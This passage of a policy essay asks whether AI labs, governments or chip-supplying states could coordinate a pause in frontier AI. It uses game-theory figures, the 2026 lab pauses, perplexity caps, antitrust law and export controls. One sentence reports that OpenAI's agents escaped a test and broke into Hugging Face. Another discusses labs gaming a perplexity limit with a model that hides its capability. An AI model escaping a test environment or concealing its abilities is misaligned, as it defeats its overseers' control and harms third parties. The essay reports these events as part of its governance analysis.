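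The GCSP article is more hopeful about small steps, arguing that countries almost never begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology and that the rules for civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all grew out of narrow, practical measures. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the dialogue, but airlines, reactor operators and health ministries had little to lose from each other's safety, whereas a halt would require each power to give up a contest it hopes to win. The earlier regimes also had decades to grow. If MIRI is right about how quickly others could catch up, the United States and China have only a couple of years in which a halt between them would be enough.

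## Could the leading AI companies do it themselves?

A handful of companies decide when to train the next AI model, and they could hold back without a treaty between governments. The number that must hold back for each of them to gain depends on how close behind their rivals are and on how much of the harm from a catastrophe each company counts as its own loss.

### How far apart are the labs?

In early December 2026, the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other large American developers are xAI and Meta. The order at the top changes often. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, there was talk of a "generational leap", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two weeks later, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) described Anthropic as winning.

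The gaps between frontier AI developers are small. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei has an interest in the answer, but the lower end of the 6-to-12-month range matches MIRI's estimate of the Chinese gap.

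These gaps limit what a pause can achieve. Suppose the labs would build a dangerous system at times t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, starting with the leader. If the first m labs each pause for a time d, the first dangerous system arrives later by

min(d, tₘ₊₁ − t₁)

The world gains either the length of the pause or the time the nearest outsider takes to catch up, whichever is shorter.

For example, suppose the second lab is one month behind the leader, the third two months, the fourth three and the fifth five. The Chinese labs, treated as one, are nine months behind, and the next developer after them is two years behind. If the leader pauses alone for a year, the world gains one month. If the first three labs pause, it gains three months, and if all five American labs pause, it gains nine months. But if the second lab refuses and the other four pause, the world gains only one month.

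### What a company stands to lose

A government weighing a catastrophe can count the harm to its whole population, but a company's shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however many people its system harms. The company's managers and staff could also die in the worst catastrophes, so how much the company has at stake depends partly on who makes the decision and what they care about.

In the two-power example, each member loses 100 in a catastrophe and needs coverage of 0.57 to gain. A lab that counted only half of that loss would need coverage of 0.80. If it counted a quarter, it would break even only if every developer in the world held back, and if it counted less than a quarter, it would never gain.

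For a pause, coverage is the time gained divided by the length of the pause. The table combines this with the invented gaps above and keeps the other costs from the two-power example the same for every pause length.

| Length of pause | Labs needed if each counts all the harm | Labs needed if each counts half |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2 | 3 |
| 6 months | 4 | 4 |
| 1 year | 5 | 6, including China's |
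| 2 years | 6, including China's | 6, including China's |

The race loss may also be larger for a company, because its customers can switch to a rival's model within days and its engineers may leave for the rival too. If the race loss doubled to 12, labs that counted half the harm would need coverage of 0.875, and a six-month pause would require all five American labs.

Investors add to the pressure. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in September, after two profitable quarters, and saw a potential market of $30 trillion. But when Amodei announced in November that the company had delayed its next training run, its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since Amodei made other announcements at the same time. Still, investors evidently didn't see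 a delay of several weeks as a serious loss.

Restraint can also help a company recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when new employees chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top".

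If such benefits were worth 1 to a lab, its fixed cost would fall from 2 to 1. A lab that counted half the harm would then need coverage of 0.70, and five labs, instead of six, would be enough to profit from a one-year pause. However, Amodei was describing his own company, and rivals are more likely to copy a practice that requires little of them than one that sets back their progress by months.

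### What the labs did in 2026

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If governments are that slow, companies may have to act first. But the next public move came from the companies' employees, who asked the government for help.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July, warned that companies could be close to automating AI research and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to control. It asked the US government to back international work on the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't ask for a pause. According to the statement, companies couldn't do this alone because each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

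By the end of the first day, 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. The total later reached 1,386. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral among the signers' employers. All five large American labs therefore had staff on the list, though an employee's signature doesn't commit the employer.

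OpenAI's leaders came closer to endorsing it. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman also said he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow development.

After OpenAI's agents escaped a test that summer and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from sponsors of three state AI laws, called the summer's reports of misbehaving agents a "warning shot". An accident at one lab can therefore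 lead to stricter rules for all of them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps. Labs would first give outside evaluators, such as METR, nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

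The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed the idea of pacing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the White House at the end of the month. Amodei says the accord encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluators. But the accord's message to the companies was to press ahead and police themselves, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

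On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones.

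The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree to limit how far AI may surpass people and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They also said that OpenAI had paused training and evaluating its top models in September "at a real competitive cost".

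These two pauses show how labs can partly coordinate without an agreement. If OpenAI lost about as much time in September as Anthropic did in November, the effect on the first dangerous system would be about the same as if they had agreed to pause together. But each lab took a risk that the other would not follow, and neither pause held back Google.

### What six weeks buys

The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier,” Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 6% of the delay's length.

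The estimate is so low because only pretraining stops. Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas, improving training methods and using existing models to speed up their work. They can then apply whatever they have learned when the run begins in January. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

The figure also covers only capabilities. It leaves out any safety Anthropic gains by protecting its weights or improving alignment, and any influence on other labs. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could matter more than postponing the run.

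In Gan's scenario, where the chance of catastrophe starts at 75%, a pause of two and a half days would lower it to about 74.8%. One company postponing a training run would reduce the risk by an amount of the same order of magnitude, if ordinary safety research continued at its usual rate.

Waiting before using a new model for research slows development more, because each model helps build the next. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates are as follows.

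| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |

The 14-day estimate assumes the wait continues as AI takes over more of the research. The longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in the models, which Lifland calls generous. The ranges around these medians are wide.

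*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay is longer than a single wait because each new model has to wait in turn. But researchers keep working with the previous model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse, so the delay is still far short of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

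If only one lab waits, it can postpone the first dangerous system only until a rival builds one. With a competitor one month behind, even the 37-day delay would postpone that system by only about 30 days.

### Agreeing on a limit

Labs that wanted to do more would need to agree on what counts as holding back. On 22 November, Pachocki suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, or word fragment, in a text it hasn't seen. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Under the proposal, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), labs would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor them better, for instance by finding a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning.

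OpenAI's scores are logarithms of perplexity. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a score of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and says that models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the later models' uncertainty to a choice among 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, which correspond to a choice among about 2.0 tokens.

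Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with the company's scores and two objections. The first was that each lab tests its models on its own private code, so the labs' scores aren't comparable. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two labs' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total score of 90. If the first lab splits the passage into 120 tokens and the second into 150, their scores per token are 0.75 and 0.60. A rule that stops any lab scoring below 0.68 would stop the second lab but not the first, even though their models are equally good.

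An outside evaluator could solve this problem by testing every model on the same hidden text and scoring it per character. That wouldn't answer Kaplan's second objection, that perplexity misses what happens after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both score about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference comes from later training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. If labs capped only pretraining, they could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

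A lab could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still think the limit would do some good alongside other measures. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that labs use for AI research and development, which would also cover training after pre-training.

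The two companies also differ over who should check that labs stop at the limit. The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier or government overseer in either OpenAI essay, while Kaplan suggested evaluators working inside the labs. Without an outside check, a lab that stopped would have to take its rivals' word that they had stopped too.

### Would an agreement be legal?

Even a well-measured limit could break American law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering its benefits, and they could see an agreement to train fewer or weaker models the same way. The companies could face prosecution, and customers could sue for three times their losses.

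Safety is a poor defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering association's rule that stopped its members from competing on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court replied that anyone who thought competition itself was harmful should take the argument to Congress.

The White House's approval wouldn't necessarily protect the labs either. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies for propping up petrol prices, even though the companies said federal officials had approved of the scheme.

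A company that acts alone faces much less legal risk. Anthropic can postpone a training run or admit evaluators without making an agreement with a competitor. The law is therefore an obstacle mainly when k is 2 or more, which in the table above means any pause much longer than six weeks.

Labs have some ways around the antitrust problem. Courts are more willing to weigh the benefits of a common safety standard than those of a cap on output, so a rule about monitoring might be upheld where a limit on training would not. Congress has also softened the antitrust rules for joint research, which would help labs study alignment together but wouldn't help them agree to stop other research. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't plan to challenge an agreement, though private plaintiffs could still sue.

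The surest solution is for Congress to impose the limit, because companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a pact. They may lobby together for such a law. Amodei accepts in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and he outlines legislation in his November essay. This weakens the case that the companies can do it themselves, since their most effective option still depends on government.

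### Developers who stay outside

The five American labs could not bind Chinese companies or developers who release open-weight models. With a lead of 6 to 12 months, the American labs could pause for about that long before the first Chinese lab caught up.

The leading companies could try to lengthen their lead. They could better protect their model weights against theft, which was one purpose of Anthropic's delay. Amodei has also called for a crackdown on developers who copy better models through industrial-scale distillation, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Neither measure would stop rivals from making progress on their own.

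Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether the lead is long enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland reads the November essay as implying that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough, and replies that learning to build superintelligence safely will probably take many years. The American labs could supply most of the extra safety work if one year of it is enough, but they can't do so without China if it takes five.

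Neither Amodei nor Lifland has shown how long the work will take. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that things will go well if everyone does their job. Lifland's estimate is also a judgement, but relying on a one-year answer is riskier, because a company that has used up its lead can't get it back.

### Why don't they just stop?

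*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. A driver who can't see the edge should stop. Häggström had taken Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow to 50, but thinks a 14-day wait amounts to slowing only to 85.

Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology will bring great benefits. He also believes that people can build it safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

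The comparison with a car leaves out competing companies. If Anthropic stopped for good and its nearest rival was a month behind, the first dangerous system would arrive at most a month later. Stopping could still be useful, because Anthropic could continue its safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader that slowed down until its rival caught up lost only 1.5% of its expected profits. A lab that says it can't afford a short pause should explain why its loss would be so much larger.

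Lifland proposes using a pause to start negotiations. American developers would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, which would gain time and show China they were serious. If China still refused to join, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. This answers part of Amodei's objection, because the pause would end before a rival took the lead. But one company could not do it alone, since the other American labs would pass it long before the negotiations finished.

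Karpf objects to leaving the decision to Amodei at all, because Anthropic stands to gain so much from the race. This conflict of interest is a good reason to distrust a lab's own judgement of how much restraint it can manage, although Amodei also asks for outside evaluators and legislation.

### Pairing labs through a matchmaker

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* proposes a way for labs to pay for safety without a treaty or a pause. An independent matchmaker would help pairs of labs share computing power, data and designs, charge a fee for each deal, and spend the money on alignment research. The paper argues that even one deal would add to safety, so two labs would be enough to start.

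The proposal aims to fix the problem in the earlier winner-takes-all example, where labs rush to launch AGI once it is worth more than 1.1, although launching brings a net gain on average only above 6.7. The paper calls the range between these values the "Suicide Region". Alignment research would narrow this range by making a safe launch more likely. If the chance of a safe launch rose from 90% to 99%, labs would rush above 1.0, and launching would bring a net gain on average above about 1.5.

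The range disappears completely only when

(1 − π)D ≤ IS / (1 − 2S)

where, as before, π is the chance of a safe launch, D the damage from an unsafe one (50 in the example), I the cost of building AGI (1) and S the follower's share of its value. With a follower's share of 10%, π would have to reach 99.75%. With a share of 40%, 96% would be enough. If the winner takes everything, the range never quite closes while any risk remains, and the paper's proof excludes that case.

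The fee raises another difficulty. Sharing resources brings AGI closer, so the paper sets the fee equal to the extra damage this is expected to cause. Substituting that fee into the paper's condition for a worthwhile deal gives

V > λ(1 − π)D / μ

where V is the value of AGI to each lab, λ the rate at which safety research reduces the risk and μ the rate at which V grows. The gain from sharing cancels out, so a more productive partnership doesn't make the fee easier to afford. Suppose it takes five years of safety research to reach π = 90%, which makes λ about 0.46. If V grows by 20% a year, labs will pay the fee only when V is above 11.5, well outside the range in which they are tempted to race too early. If it grows by 100% a year, they will pay above 2.3, and the scheme could work through most of that range.

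The paper also assumes that direct deals between labs cost too much to arrange, so the labs would need a matchmaker. But Google already supplies computing power to Anthropic, one of its closest rivals. The paper answers that a lab that bypassed the matchmaker would lose access to future deals. This threat could work among a few companies that expected to trade for years, but it would be weak just before one of them launched AGI. An agreement among competitors to exclude one of them could also violate antitrust law.

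Most importantly, the money has to improve safety without making AI more powerful. The paper shows that if too much of the research does both, no number of deals will solve the problem. In the more exact version of its argument, any overlap means that expanding the scheme far enough speeds up AI more than it improves safety. The paper recommends funding only projects that score low on a measure of this overlap, but says that for interpretability research, which studies how models work inside, there is no agreed test.

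Even if the scheme worked as intended, it would be mostly limited to one country. According to the paper, export controls and investment rules would probably block almost any deal between American and Chinese programmes, and a government project could ignore the matchmaker.

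## Could the states that control chip production enforce it?

A handful of countries make almost all the advanced chips used to train frontier models. Chokepoint states, whose firms supply hard-to-replace parts of the chip supply chain, could refuse chips and the machines for making them to anyone who kept building dangerous AI. A free-rider that stayed outside the coalition would still benefit from the lower risk but would lose these supplies.

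### How a club makes free-riding expensive

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) applied the idea of penalising outsiders to climate treaties. Countries in the club would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries that stayed out. Such a club can succeed only if each member gains after paying its dues, penalising outsiders costs members little, and no member wants to leave.

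Nordhaus tested clubs in a 15-region model of the world economy. In one example, the carbon price is $25 a ton, the other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| Tariff on outsiders | US joins | US stays out | US gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

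Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four carbon prices Nordhaus tried. A 3% tariff achieved all the possible gains at $25 a ton, and a 5% tariff achieved nearly all of them at $50. At $100, even a 10% tariff didn't get every region to join, because deep emissions cuts are much more expensive while the harm from a given tariff stays the same. Similarly, a penalty that kept countries in an agreement on safety testing might be far too small to keep them in a halt.

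A chip club would also lack two advantages of the climate club. First, members of the climate club profit from the tariffs they charge, while a country that refuses to sell chips loses money. Tariff income accounts for $36.7 billion of the American gain in the example. Without it, the United States would still do better by joining than by staying out, but only by $7.4 billion. Second, Nordhaus assumes that outsiders don't retaliate because the climate treaty would come with changes to trade law that forbid it, but China has signed no such promise about chips.

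Members need not all accept the same obligations. Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, adds a second tier of countries that must charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's carbon price or face tariffs. The stable first tier includes only the United States and the European Union, yet the scheme cuts emissions four and a half times as much as countries would separately. The leading pair sets a higher carbon price than it otherwise would because each increase also raises the price the second tier must charge. An AI agreement could similarly put its strictest limits on the two powers and require less of countries with little to restrain.

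### The penalty that would keep China in

In the two-power example, China gets 3.9 if it holds back with the United States and 4.4 if it leaves while the United States holds back alone. A penalty above 0.5 is therefore enough to keep China in, and the United States no longer has to threaten to quit. The penalty has to be larger in less favourable cases.

| Situation | Penalty needed to keep China in |
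|---|---|
| The US would carry on alone | 0.5 |
| The US controls 0.75 of dangerous development and China 0.15 | 1.4 |
| The US and the rest of the world would carry on together | 1.7 |
| The US would carry on alone, and China puts the danger at 3% | 2.2 |

In the last case, the penalty keeps China in the coalition even though China estimates that it is 0.86 worse off than if nobody had held back. So a penalty can make a coalition stable without making it profitable for every member.

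The penalty also has to end when China cooperates. The United States already denies China its best chips, and if China would get no more of them by restraining its AI development, it would lose nothing by refusing. The denial may even make China harder to keep in the coalition. If the denial halved China's share of dangerous development and the American share grew to 0.75, the penalty needed to keep China in would rise from 0.5 to 1.4.

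### From Dutch machines to American designs

The chain begins with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. Inside each machine, mirrors from the German company Zeiss direct ultraviolet light onto a silicon wafer. The wafer is coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical that comes mostly from Japan. Tokyo Electron makes most of the machines that apply it.

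TSMC, in Taiwan, uses this equipment to make processors and then packages them with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that feed data to the processor fast enough for AI. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of this memory. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips, using mostly American design software.

| Step | Main suppliers | Approximate share, 2025 |
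|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| EUV mirrors | Zeiss (Germany) | 100% |
| Photoresist | Several Japanese firms | 90% |
| Photoresist-coating machines | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 90% |
| Most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | 80% |
| High-bandwidth memory | Micron (United States) | 20% |
| AI chip design | Nvidia (United States) | 80% or more |
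| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (United States) | 60% |

These are rounded industry estimates, and the memory shares in particular can change a good deal within a year.

Taiwan could stop most of the world's supply of AI chips within months by refusing orders for them, because no other manufacturer has the capacity to replace TSMC. South Korea could cut off most of the memory but would need the United States to stop Micron from supplying it. The Netherlands and Germany could each prevent anyone from buying new EUV machines, but chip factories would keep using their existing machines until those needed parts or servicing. A Japanese cutoff of photoresist would take effect faster, because stored photoresist spoils within months.

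The United States has the widest reach. Its export rules can cover foreign products made with American technology, which is used at nearly every step of chip production. Even the lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML depend on a light source developed in San Diego. The United States can therefore block many Dutch, Korean or Taiwanese sales without those governments' consent, though doing so puts some strain on its alliances.

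Using a chokepoint can weaken it. In 2019 Japan tightened its controls on three chipmaking materials sold to South Korea, including photoresist. Korean companies found some supplies elsewhere, and the South Korean government paid for domestic production. EUV machines are much harder to replace than chemicals, but China has more money and a stronger motive to replace them than South Korea had.

### Would the suppliers gain?

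ASML's sales to China came to about €10 billion in 2024, or 0.9% of Dutch national income. If the Dutch government valued avoiding a catastrophe at one year of national income, giving up those sales for a year would be worthwhile if doing so lowered the risk by 0.9 percentage points. If it valued avoiding the catastrophe at ten years of income, 0.09 points would be enough. So lost sales alone needn't stop a government that takes the danger seriously, provided the embargo works.

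Retaliation by China could cost more. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports of the company's chips, carmakers began to run short, and the Dutch suspended their order within two months. China also dominates the refining of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and much other equipment. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a US Senate subcommittee that Beijing wants to buy the most advanced technology while rationing minerals and magnets through licences.

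The states that supply chips could hardly use them to force the United States to stop building AI. TSMC gets roughly three-quarters of its revenue from North American customers, so a halt to building AI in the United States would hurt it more than an embargo on China would. Taiwan also relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, and Japan and South Korea host American troops.

With the United States, the suppliers could form a profitable coalition without China. Suppose the United States restrains its own dangerous development and an embargo stops half of such development elsewhere. Coverage rises from 0.55 to 0.775, so the United States gains 2.85 instead of losing 0.3, before counting its lost chip sales. If the embargo cost nothing, the United States would break even once it stopped about 5% of dangerous development elsewhere. But if restraint has no effect until coverage reaches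 0.95, the embargo would have to stop 89% of that development.

Each sole supplier would also be a pivotal member. If the Dutch pulled out and the embargo collapsed, the United States would stop restraining itself, and the Dutch would lose the 6.2 they had gained from the lower risk. So they would stay as long as they lost less than that from forgone sales and retaliation. Memory makers would be more tempted to defect, because each could hope that the others would maintain the embargo.

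### What the alliances of 2026 are for

A chip alliance already exists in Pax Silica, a US State Department initiative to secure AI supply chains. The Netherlands joined in June 2026, although tension remained over restrictions in the American MATCH Act (Martindale, 2026, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*). Germany joined too, bringing the number of supporting countries to more than 20. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the summit's declaration on AI favoured growth over restrictions. Taiwan attended but did not sign, according to the Taiwanese outlet TechNews.

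In November, the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration that treats protecting the supply chain as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Japan and South Korea signed, and Germany and the Netherlands were due to follow a week later, the Korean outlet iNews24 reported. The signatories promise to protect sensitive AI technology that could give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage. The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

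American export rules moved in both directions in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that the government would refuse to license sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, so officials would now consider each application separately. In May, the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a license to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

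The bureau followed this in November with a rule on overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent chips they may not buy. Exporters now need licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion. Johnson reports that companies with existing deals have 90 days to get the licences (*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule also makes data centres and exporters check who ultimately owns their customers. The bureau told CBS News that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements" (*After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, 2026).

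These measures are meant mainly to secure an advantage over China. American labs can buy as many chips as they can afford, however dangerous their plans, and a Chinese company that gave up frontier training would face the same controls as one that continued. Fears about hacking and biological weapons also motivate the controls, but no rule makes a company's access to chips depend on its restraint in developing AI.

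A lead over China could still help to reduce the risk. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter controls and action against the copying of American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that safety talks with China go best when the United States is far ahead. The earlier coverage formula implies that if the United States used its whole lead for restraint, it could profit from halting alone for 21 months with a 12-month lead, or three and a half years with a 24-month lead. The longer period equals what the two powers could manage together with today's gaps. However, Anthropic wants the lead partly to keep authoritarian governments from setting the rules for AI, and as an American lab it benefits when Chinese rivals lack chips. A government that values the lead for the same reason is unlikely to use all of it for a halt.

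### How long the lever lasts

Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures are good evidence that the controls help the United States stay ahead. They are weaker evidence that a halt could be enforced, because that depends on the total amount of computing power outside the coalition. If Nvidia made the equivalent of 2 million advanced chips in a year, 4% would be 80,000, close to the 100,000 needed for a dangerous run in the earlier example. If Nvidia's output then doubled while Huawei's stayed the same, the ratio would fall to 2%.

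China's progress beyond that depends mostly on manufacturing equipment. Chhabra calls this equipment the most durable source of leverage, since a buyer can stockpile or smuggle finished chips but would struggle to reproduce the machines. China can't legally buy EUV machines and has trouble making advanced chips in large numbers without them. But Chhabra says allied controls are weaker than American ones and came too late to prevent stockpiling. Chinese factories can still get some of the tools, parts and servicing that American firms may not supply.

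Smuggling adds to the stock. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. At MIRI's figure of $31,250 per chip, that sum would buy 80,000 H100s. The servers would hold fewer than that because they contain other expensive parts, but one scheme of that size could still supply a large part of a dangerous training run.

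The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects outsiders' stocks to shrink as chips break down and become obsolete. Better training methods could easily outpace this loss. If a tenth of an outsider's chips failed each year and the computing power needed for a given capability fell to a third, the remaining chips could do 2.7 times as much work after a year as the full stock could at the start. Two-thirds of the chips would have to fail every year to cancel the improvement.

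An isolated outsider might not improve its methods that quickly. MIRI thinks a state with little computing power would need many years of research to overcome the coalition's advantage, and Anthropic notes that finding better methods takes a lot of computing power. Chip controls could therefore hold back a small newcomer for years if the coalition also stops publishing its own advances. They would slow China much less, because it already has large stocks of chips, skilled researchers and its own factories.

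### Chips that could prove compliance

A coalition that controlled chip production could also build safeguards into the chips it sold. In *Part III* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe AI chips with a separate security processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could verify what the AI chip had done, for instance that it had not taken part in a banned training run, and limit what it could do in future. The coalition could then sell chips to a country it didn't trust.

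The buyer would have to trust the seller as well. China might reasonably fear a hidden flaw that let the United States spy on its chips or switch them off. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in each device, one from each bloc. If their outputs didn't match, the device would lock, so neither bloc could secretly control it. The blocs would still need to agree on an enclosure that both trusted. Aarne and Petrie consider physical security a less established science than checking a chip's logical design.

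Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. One proposed safeguard is to pick one in every thousand finished devices at random and test it thoroughly. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this check would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 10,000, detection would be almost certain. But a training run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations needs only about 116 chips, and the check would have just an 11% chance of detecting a batch that size. Other safeguards would improve the odds, but guarantees suit an agreement that limits very large training runs much better than one that limits small ones.

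They also don't affect the chips people already own. Suppose the world has 2 million ordinary advanced chips when the coalition begins requiring guarantees, and the total stock doubles every year. After three years, seven-eighths of all chips would have guarantees, but the original 2 million would still be enough for 20 dangerous runs of 100,000 chips each. The coalition would have to register and monitor those chips, or buy them back.

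### Managing outsiders without driving China away

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a halt can work even if some countries don't sign, provided its members control chips, factories and cloud computing. Members would offer newcomers supervised computing power for approved uses and help poorer countries pay for monitoring. They would deny outsiders chips and manufacturing equipment, ban imports of their AI services, and forbid members' citizens to help with banned research anywhere. If an outsider still moved towards superintelligence, members would impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or destroy its hardware.

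MIRI's analogies with nuclear weapons show how difficult prevention can be. North Korea built a bomb despite severe sanctions, and other countries repeatedly used sabotage to slow Iran's programme. If one superintelligence is enough for a catastrophe, a halt that fails as often as nuclear non-proliferation has would not be safe enough. But an advanced AI project may be easier to disrupt than a small weapons programme, at least while it needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

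The plan also depends on China joining the coalition. MIRI expects that if the coalition includes the United States, China and their close allies, it will be virtually impossible for outsiders to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. A small country could then buy that hardware only from coalition members. If China stayed out, it could keep building AI, sell its own chips to other outsiders and offer them protection from American sanctions.

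One objection to chip controls is that they make this outcome more likely by giving China a reason to build a separate supply chain. As China succeeds, Washington has less to withhold or offer later. The controls also support Beijing's suspicion that American talk of safety is meant to preserve an American lead. Anthropic replies that China began its drive for self-sufficiency well before the controls and has made little progress with the hardest technologies. That is a good reason to doubt that lifting the controls would end the drive, but it doesn't give China a reason to accept a halt.

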